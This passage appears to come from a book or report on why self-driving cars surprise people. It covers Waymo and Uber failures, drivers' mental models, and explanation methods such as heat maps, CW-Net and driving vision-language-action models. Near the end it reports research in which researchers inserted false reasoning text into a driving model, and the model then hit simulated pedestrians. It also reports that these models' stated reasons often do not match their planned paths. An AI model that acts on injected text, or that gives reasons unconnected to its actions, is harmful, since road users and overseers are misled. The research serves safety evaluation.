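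Uber's engineers had decided that the software should discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and that it should hold back the brakes. Because these were their own decisions, they could find and change them after the crash. They made the software keep the earlier positions and brake as hard as its limit allows, even when braking can only reduce the impact.

### An update, an old feature and a school bus

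A car's software can change overnight without any visible sign to a person at the kerb. Someone who had watched Waymo cars wait for a school bus 98 times out of 98 might reasonably estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the next one won't. An update can make those observations useless for predicting what the cars will do, without the observer knowing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why, after a software release on 20 August 2025, its cars sometimes drove on while a school bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and these features had not caused the problem before. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and with the new predictions it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way.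 The older features then overrode the decision to wait.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The cause is better established than those of most such surprises, although the account is Waymo's own and the company did not state which parts were learned. Because the problem arose only when the prediction method and the older features worked together, each could have passed a separate test.

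Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix, in at least one case after a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of this case. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and sent the assistant a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. To a parent on the pavement, this would have looked just like the incidents of the previous autumn, even though the car had at first stopped correctly.

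In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The later incidents do show that the fix did not remove every cause.

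### Competing priorities in closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks may also involve one part of the software overriding another. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Elliot Slade, who was in one of them, said "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026).

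According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else had working perception and the wrong priorities, whereas a car that did not recognise the zone could not weigh it against other hazards. The report does not establish which failure occurred in Slade's car. The update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight against other hazards, and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

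Waymo returned to the freeways on 25 June, but California banned its cars from them in November after repeated entries into work zones and a widely shared video of one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold all the traffic. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recalls that followed covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such signals are rare and can contradict a green light, so either a lack of examples or a conflict of priorities could cause this failure.

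### Lawful driving that people don't expect

A car can also surprise people by obeying the law. Drivers predict other cars from what people usually do, and people often break the rules. If Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy is right that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at a stop sign, then a full stop carries about 7.6 bits of surprise for the driver behind, who may have to brake hard. At the school bus in Austin, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus.

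Uber's early tests offer some indirect evidence that such surprises cause crashes. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Drivers who did not expect the car ahead to slow down would produce that pattern. But people also often rear-end cars driven by other people, and the counts do not show how the Uber cars were braking.

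### Surprising and still safer

These incidents don't show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared the two using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which implies about 4 per million for human drivers.

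Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers judged case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22% of the 736 in which the automation was on. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

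Waymo's own newer figures, which cover 270 million miles through June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, close to the institute's independent result. They also show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but this figure rests on very few cases because such crashes are rare. In data through March 2026, Waymo reported a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 47 fewer, which implies that its vehicles had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Even if Waymo was lucky and 9 crashes would be more typical, that is still far below 50.

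A car that often surprises people may rarely crash. Phantom braking startled thousands of Tesla drivers, but NHTSA found no collisions. A car can also hit someone without doing anything strange. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries.

An average over all miles can also hide a fault that appears only in one kind of place. When NHTSA began its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations for passing buses came within roughly seven weeks, or less than one per million miles, and they added nothing to the crash rate because nobody was hit. A parent at a bus stop would instead need to know how often the cars fail to wait when they meet a school bus with its lights flashing.

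## How people misread the vehicle, and what explanations from inside the network correct

Anyone who spends time in or near a self-driving car forms an idea of what it detects and what it will do next, which psychologists call a mental model. People build this model from the car's movements, the scene around it and what they already know about driving. They seldom find out whether it is right, because someone who is wrong about why a car stops at a cone can predict the next stop just as well as someone who is right.

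### What drivers think the car can see

In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Many of the owners' explanations concerned what the car could sense. One said that the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Another thought that it sensed too many vehicles and pedestrians in the city and froze. A third, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought the opposite, that the system needed other traffic as input and failed when the road was too empty.

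Some of the owners' theories conflict. One owner's car swerved around a deer but drove straight through large boxes and potholes. Another owner had concluded that the car would not avoid "anything that does not look like a cone", which implies it would have hit the deer. These accounts show how much people's mental models can differ, even among those who have used such cars for at least six months, though a sample of sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of these ideas is.

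An owner's theory about the car can be useful even if it is wrong. An owner who thinks that crowds overwhelm the car will switch the system off near a busy boardwalk, which is sensible whatever the real cause. Owners found phantom braking harder to explain. One suspected the shadows of overpasses, which is consistent with the sunny roads described in many of the complaints to NHTSA. Another wondered whether the camera had mistaken something for a hole, then admitted to having no idea.

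None of them had a good way to check. Only one owner gave the researchers the car's data logs, which California's privacy law let her request, and she had never looked at them before. Whenever the car jerked at a gravel road near home, another owner pressed a button that sends a recording to Tesla's engineers. An update eventually helped, but the owner couldn't tell whether the recordings had contributed. Updates also made drivers' knowledge of the system outdated. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described having to cautiously relearn, after each update, what the system could do.

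Misreading the vehicle matters most just before something goes wrong. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, studied videos of real drives and found that two-thirds of drivers had not recognised the risky situation before a minor accident. When the researchers asked a larger online crowd to judge risks, people gave too much weight to how bad an accident would be and too little to how likely it was.

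### The nearest cause and the imagined driver

Every event has many causes, and people select a few of them as the explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, lists unexpectedness among the things that lead them to select a cause. People also generally judge an event near the end of a causal chain to be more of a cause than an earlier one, according to studies reviewed in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). A traffic cone beside a stopped car is both unexpected and near the end of the chain, so passengers may select it as the cause even if the recordings that trained the network contributed more to the stop. Passengers can't see those recordings, which were made years earlier and miles away.

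When a vehicle stops for no obvious reason, people may ask what would have made them stop. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020) suggests that participants in its study may have put themselves in a robot's place without being aware of it, since they gave only trivial reasons for their answers about the robot, such as that an answer made the most sense. The study did not test this idea.

The evidence is firmer that people treat the car as something with goals. Philosophers and psychologists call this the intentional stance: predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the people who wrote explanations for their study that the car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car. The judges preferred explanations that gave a purpose for the car's actions, whichever group had written them.

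The intentional stance, which means predicting behavior by attributing beliefs and goals, often works well. Someone who intends to drive home will still get there if the usual road is closed, so knowing their goal is more useful than knowing their route. The same is true of a robotaxi and its destination. The stance also helps people understand some errors. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a car that runs into a wall after debris on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. Most people would immediately understand this as a false belief about the speed limit and would not suspect the car of wanting to speed.

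But people who take this stance also assume that the car has all of a human driver's abilities. A person who stops for one cyclist has seen the cyclist and will probably stop for the next. A car can stop for a cyclist even when its planner has not registered the cyclist and is not likely to stop for the next one, as engineers at Motional, an American robotaxi company, discovered on a test track.

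### Reading the car from the pavement

People outside a self-driving car can judge it only by its movement. Human drivers use movement to communicate, creeping forward to claim a turn or slowing early to offer one. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes such movements as a way to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A self-driving car's movements look like the same signals even when its software did not produce them as signals.

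In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined the resulting confusion by analysing 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the scenes. A family of four is waiting at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family finally steps into the road, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

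The family's reading was reasonable, because a human driver who ignores a wave and waits for 11 seconds is insisting that the pedestrians go first. But the car may have stopped only because people were close to its path, and started again for reasons unrelated to the wave. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a double problem, that the car halts and that nobody can tell whether it is yielding. It also mentions cars that appear to wait for another car and then set off just as that car moves.

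Videos that people choose to upload will contain more odd moments than ordinary driving does, so they can't show how often this happens. The problem has also continued since 2023. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown has since filmed self-driving cars at American four-way junctions, where drivers work out who goes first partly from small movements. The cars took a long time to decide, and sometimes started at the same moment as another car, then stopped again. Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who rode and filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Even when stopping seems the safest choice to an engineer, people nearby will read something into it, and it may give them the wrong idea.

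Other drivers adjust to what they think the car will do. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), a human driver slowed down on the approach to a junction although neither vehicle had to stop for the other. The study tentatively attributes this to hesitation about the self-driving car, though people might slow for any car at such a junction. Some drivers instead take advantage of the car. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said, "It doesn't dare to compete for lanes or cut in", and reported that other cars cut in front of it as a result. Although "dare" is the wrong word for a planner, someone who thinks of the car this way can still predict what it will do.

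Sometimes even a careful onlooker couldn't work out why a self-driving car behaved as it did. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test in which a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, stopped in a junction and blocked traffic. It was yielding to a vehicle on the crossing road, even though that vehicle had a red light. The path-prediction software had no information about traffic lights, so it predicted that the other vehicle would drive straight through. Anyone watching would have known that the other vehicle had to stop, and so would have ruled out yielding as the reason the car had stopped.

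### Heat maps show where, not why

Engineers have tried to replace guesses like these with evidence from inside the network. One of the older methods lays a heat map over the camera image, with bright colours where the network "pays attention". The word is a technical one. An attention layer calculates a weight for each region of the image and multiplies the region's features by it. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, who use a current version of the method, write the step as

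F″ = M ⊗ F′

F′ is a grid of features that earlier layers extracted from the image, M is a grid of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies each feature by the weight in the same position. Features with a weight near 1 pass to the later layers almost unchanged, while those with a weight near 0 shrink to almost nothing. The heat map is M drawn in colour.

The map highlights the cone in the same way whether the network registered it as a sign of a closed lane, confused it with a parked vehicle, or registered it as harmless and stopped the car for some other reason.

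A region's brightness on the map isn't even a reliable guide to how much it contributes. Suppose the region around the cone has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0.1, while a patch of shadow has a weight of 0.3 and a feature value of 2. The cone is three times as bright because its weight is three times as large, but it contributes only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the shadow contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Later layers may discard either contribution, and only a counterfactual test would reveal this.

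A heat map can also strengthen a mistaken belief. A driver who already blames the cone, for example, would probably take a bright cone on the map as proof. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that an explanation draws attention to a few features and away from the rest, so people attribute too much to those few. Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* that people who misinterpret a ranking of the important features in a single decision can come away with a wrong idea of the whole system.

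Hosseini Azad and colleagues consider visual explanations incomplete on their own, so their network also selects reasons from a fixed list of 21, such as a red light or a pedestrian in the way. It first scores four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right), then feeds those scores into a second component that picks the reasons. Their main measure, the Joint F1 score, gives credit only if the action and the reason both match the dataset's labels. This rewards reasons that a person would accept. However, the network picks the reasons after it scores the actions, so switching off the second component would not change the car's decision.

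### A planner that has to go through named concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which puts the explanation before the decision. Researchers at MIT and Motional developed CW-Net, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

Motional's experimental planner generates a set of candidate paths and gives each one a score. A large network f takes in the scene s and a candidate path τ and turns them into a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A final part, the reward layer R, turns the list into a score:

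score(τ) = R(f(s, τ))

The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net keeps f but replaces R with two new parts. The first is a concept classifier C, which converts the long list into a short one with a number for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer R′, which receives only those numbers:

score(τ) = R′(C(f(s, τ)))

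Two paths with the same concept numbers must therefore get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. The cone can influence the planner only by changing at least one concept number.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two concepts, and that R′ multiplies "making progress" by 2 and "approaching stopped vehicle" by −5, then adds the results.

| Path | Making progress | Approaching stopped vehicle | Score | Score with the stopped-vehicle number set to 0 |
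|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 − 3.5 = −1.7 | 1.8 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The planner chooses to stop because stopping scores −0.5 and driving on scores −1.7. If an engineer sets the stopped-vehicle number to zero, the planner drives on. This counterfactual test takes only a few sums and checks directly whether the stopped vehicle was the reason for stopping. A heat map doesn't allow a comparable test because no single number in it represents a stopped vehicle.

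MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, puts the difference in driving ability between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1%. CW-Net is a substitute for the original planner, so an explanation of its choice explains the original planner's choice only where the two agree. The small difference in ability is reassuring about the average drive, but it doesn't show whether they agree at a particular cone.

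### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed the system in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a closed course, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations in which the car's behaviour was surprising.

In one case, which involved parked vehicles, the researchers used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner without feeding into its decision. The labels may still have reflected what was happening in the network, but the formula above does not guarantee this, because the planner could have based its path on something the labels left out.

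In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none. When the team took the cone away, the car stopped again.

More drives past the cone would never have corrected the driver. Probability theory gives the reason. After each observation, the odds between two explanations change as follows:

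new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the cone is the cause ÷ chance if the phantom vehicle is)

Suppose the driver initially thinks the cone is 50 times as likely as a phantom vehicle to have caused a stop. Both explanations predict a stop at that spot with near certainty, so the odds are still about 50 to 1 after a hundred stops. With the cone gone, if the driver allows a 5% chance that the car would stop there for some unrelated reason, one stop lowers the odds to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 to 1. A second lowers them to 0.125 to 1, or 8 to 1 against the cone.

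Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause, but didn't by itself show that the phantom vehicle was responsible. A patch on the road surface or a building at the edge of the track could also have been the cause. The evidence for the phantom vehicle is the display, together with the fact that the planner's score goes through the concept numbers. Tomov says that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, which fits this evidence but doesn't explain what in the scene triggered it.

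In the third case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver credited the planner. The display showed a low number for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious, which later analysis showed was wise. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use cyclist data. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system stopped the car.

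The car always stopped for cyclists even though its planner did not recognize them, and the driver could not have learned this by watching. The case also shows a limit of the method. CW-Net covers only the planner, but other systems can also apply the brakes. No concept triggered these stops, contrary to Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The low number gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner, but engineers had to find the backup system's role in the stops by other means.

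### Whether people changed their minds

One safety driver's reactions are limited evidence, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. They measured how strongly participants agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour, such as that it stopped because of the cone. Average agreement was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. The difference was 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

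The effect is less impressive than its size suggests. The display showed people, more or less directly, that the belief in question was wrong, and they accepted this. In a fourth case, left out of the reported results, the explanation was wrong and still swayed people. The drop in agreement with the wrong account therefore shows that the explanations persuade people, and in the three reported cases they happened to persuade them of a better account. The study measured what people believed about the car, not how far they would depend on it.

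The *Nature* version comes closer to a harder test by asking people to predict what the car will do, so a confident but wrong belief scores badly. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, a sensible comparison because almost any extra information might help. The concept explanations improved predictions, including in surprising events. The recordings were made on public roads in Las Vegas with a person driving, so the results provide little evidence about how people would cope with a planner in control.

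A driver also has to read the display as events unfold. Drivers needed time to interpret CW-Net's probabilities, according to The Rundown's account of the researchers' project page, which also describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. A driver with two seconds to decide whether to brake may be better off looking at the road.

### Wrong about the road, right about the planner

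Kenny and colleagues report that the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54% and a precision of 23%. Precision is the share of positive reports that are correct, so when the display showed a concept, it was wrong more than three times out of four. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and zero for bicycles.

A classifier with 20% precision can provide some useful information. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle in 20 moments out of 1,000, and the classifier reports a stopped vehicle in 80 moments and is right in 16 of them. Its precision is 16 ÷ 80 = 20%. The chance of a stopped vehicle is 2% overall, so one is ten times as likely when the classifier reports it. The classifier is still far too unreliable for a passenger who wants to know what is on the road ahead.

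An explanation can be faithful to the planner even when it is wrong about the road. In the cone case, "There is a stopped vehicle ahead" was false, but "The planner stopped because its stopped-vehicle number was high" could still be true. A faithful explanation of a mistake will often have to mention something that isn't there. If CW-Net had described the empty track correctly, the driver would not have learned why the car stopped.

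How much the classifier's low precision matters depends on the design. When the classifier sits in the decision path, its errors become the planner's errors, because R′ has no other information to use. The bicycle result also makes some sense, since a classifier that reads a planner with no data about cyclists is unlikely to find them. When the classifier runs alongside the planner, as it did with the parked vehicles, a wrong label may be wrong about both the road and the planner, so low precision is a much more serious objection.

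The weak point is the label "approaching stopped vehicle", which the researchers gave to the number. Strictly, faithfulness is a property of the number, not the label. If the number is high four times out of five when no stopped vehicle is there, it may be tracking something else that often accompanied stopped vehicles in the training data, such as a dark shape low in the lane. The sentence "this number caused the stop" would still be true, but "the planner took something for a stopped vehicle" would be an interpretation, and possibly a bad one. Small differences in the number add to the doubt, because a value of 0.31 in one scene and 0.34 in another may carry information unrelated to vehicles, which R′ can learn to use.

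Engineers can test this by placing real stopped vehicles on the track and removing them, then doing the same with shadows, cones and dark patches, to see which ones the number tracks. If it tracks the vehicles and only occasionally jumps for something else, the label is accurate and the planner has a fault that more training data might fix. If it tracks the dark patches, the display needs a different label, and the driver who learned to expect phantom vehicles has replaced one wrong mental model with another.

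## Driving models that state their reasons in words

CW-Net's display could name only concepts its designers had chosen in advance. A driving VLA writes its own sentences, so it can mention a fallen tree or an officer's hand signal without a prepared label. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 171 papers on how driving models reason. They consider readability the main advantage of text, since people can compare it with traffic rules or show it to passengers. They think the main weakness of text is its loose connection to what the car does.

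### How one model produces a sentence and a path

Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip maker Nvidia with about 10 billion parameters, is a common choice for experiments. It takes in camera images and the car's recent movement, then writes a sentence that gives an action and a reason, such as slowing down because a traffic light is red. After that it outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In terms of probability:

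p(text, path | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(path | text, scene)

The model first writes a sentence, with probability p(text | scene), and then chooses a path, with probability p(path | text, scene). Because the second step also uses the scene, the model can compute the path from the images alone. In that case p(path | text, scene) equals p(path | scene), and the sentence has no effect on the path.

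These models differ in how the text can affect the planned path. AutoVLA writes the path as a continuation of its text, choosing from a fixed list of short movements. Alpamayo has a separate path generator that uses the language model's internal results for both the images and the sentence. ORION answers three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then condenses the result into a vector for its planner, which never receives the words.

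Suppose a model writes that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that offering this as an explanation implies that the car's path depends on the text and that the text depends on the scene. If both are true, the sentence helped to slow the car, and the pedestrian was a real cause of the slowing. The usual tests check neither, because they compare the text with reference answers and, separately, the path with a recorded drive.

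### Editing the model's own text

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the path follows the text. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, changed the text, and had the model compute the path again from the same images and random seed. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others they changed the stated decision by having a language model rewrite it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or pasting in a decision from another scene.

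Any change of wording can disturb a language model slightly, even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase

The path shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. If reversing a decision shifts the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it shifts the path by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for the other 0.6. For comparison, the researchers blanked the camera images, which shifted the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that shift.

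| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning text affects its driving more than replacing it with text that means the opposite. This is likely because its training always included some text, so missing text is unfamiliar input. Someone who tested AutoVLA only by deleting its reasoning would wrongly conclude that the reasoning steers the car. For ORION, changing the stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

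Of the four models, only Alpamayo 1.5 clearly shifted its path in response to all three changes in the sentence's meaning. Yet deleting the sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. Apparently the images alone are usually enough to produce the path that the sentence describes, so the sentence has a visible effect only when it contradicts them.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection between the stated reasons and the driving weak, because even the largest change of meaning had only about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the stated decision shifted Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its far end, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. A false sentence also shouldn't fully override what the cameras show, so a small effect isn't purely a fault.

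### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues removed supposed causes from recorded video, as had been done with the cone on Motional's test track. When a model's text gave an object as its reason, they used image-editing software to erase that object from every camera view, along with shadows and reflections that might have revealed that it had been there. The model then generated new text and a new path. The researchers made edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

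The new text never referred to the erased object as still present. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the text describes the picture. Finding out whether the object had caused the path requires checking whether the path changes without it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had given a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. When the truck was erased, the model wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. So the truck was not needed to produce that path, and the new sentence did not match the path. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

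People can also check directly whether the text is true. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real drives. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, and 43 of those made a claim that the images did not support, such as saying a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers picked the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving would probably produce a lower error rate.

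### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. For scenes where a model's text gave its direction as left or right, they checked on which side of its starting line the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. For Alpamayo 1.5, the typical "left" path and the typical "right" path ended one centimetre apart.

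Bends in the road could distort this measure. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane for a distance s ends up about s²/2R to the side of its original heading. At 15 metres per second, a 6.4-second path is 96 metres long. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car would shift sideways by 96² ÷ 2,000, or about 4.6 metres, which is several times more than a small move within the lane.

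Yu and colleagues found a case of this kind. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car had moved left, as it had said it would, by about 1.5 metres. If left and right bends are equally common, a model that always carries out its small nudges could still score about 50% on the endpoint test, with almost no gap between its typical left and right paths. Manalu and colleagues measured results very close to these, and they describe no correction for the shape of the lane.

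The result for Alpamayo could therefore come from a model that doesn't follow its own text, or from one that does but is driving on winding roads. AutoVLA did well on the same dataset, so bends don't make the measure unreliable for every model, but "left" may more often mean a full turn in AutoVLA's text. Yu and colleagues offer a better estimate for Alpamayo 1.5, because their annotators took the road into account. The path didn't follow the text in 26 of the 100 cases where the text was reliable. That figure covers braking and yielding as well as steering, and one person labelled most of the cases.

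Negating the decision in AutoVLA's text barely changed its path, so the text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instruction. AutoVLA's high score therefore doesn't make its text a faithful explanation.

### When the road is empty

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that text had much stronger effects on some of the same models. They placed the models on simulated roads with nothing to brake for and replaced the models' reasoning with sentences the researchers had written. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure, which changed nothing.

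Inserting a false statement that there was a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 plan to cover 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. Repeating the statement at every planning step left the car 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while generating text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When that text was replaced with a sentence about accelerating, the model finished the route every time.

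ORION also braked for some inserted texts, but not because of what they meant. One text shortened its planned path in 81.9% of steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81.4%. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's text matched its speed changes better than Alpamayo's did, so anyone who only compared each model's text with its driving would have wrongly judged ORION to be the more faithful model.

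The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. Without the false text, it had always stopped for these obstacles. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane. Text seems to have most influence when the images give the model little information, which helps to explain why Manalu and colleagues found smaller effects on real roads. The simulator's images also differ from the real footage that Alpamayo learned from, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effects they measured as upper limits.

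These crashes show that faithful explanations carry a risk, because when the text steers the car, a false sentence can cause a collision. Text that has little influence on the driving avoids this risk, but it can't explain what the car does.

### Questions about causes

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can tell which things in a scene matter. For example, a car might be driving through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the crosswalk and a van is parked off to the side. The researchers call the light active, because removing it would change how the car is driving now. The pedestrian is dormant, because one step into the road within half a second would make the car respond. The van is a distractor, because it is visible but has no plausible effect on the car.

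The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such scenes with the help of a language model, and people corrected the labels on which the questions were based. Some questions ask what would happen if the light turned red, and others ask whether the car would still have gone through if the light had been red at the time. About five in six are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options, so random guessing would score 45.8%.

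The test covered three general vision-language models and ten driving VLAs. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, scored highest at 70.6%, and the best driving VLA scored 69.3%. WiseAD, Alpamayo 1.5, SimLingo and OmniDrive all scored below chance, from 39% down to 24%. Poor causal reasoning may not fully explain the low scores, because the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. ORION scored zero on the four-option questions, which the researchers attribute to answer format.

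Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's score on these questions and the accuracy of its paths (r = −0.1). They conclude that language and driving are separate abilities in current models. But the correlation is based on only 13 models, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, and the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. Comparing models also can't show whether changing a model's text would change its path.

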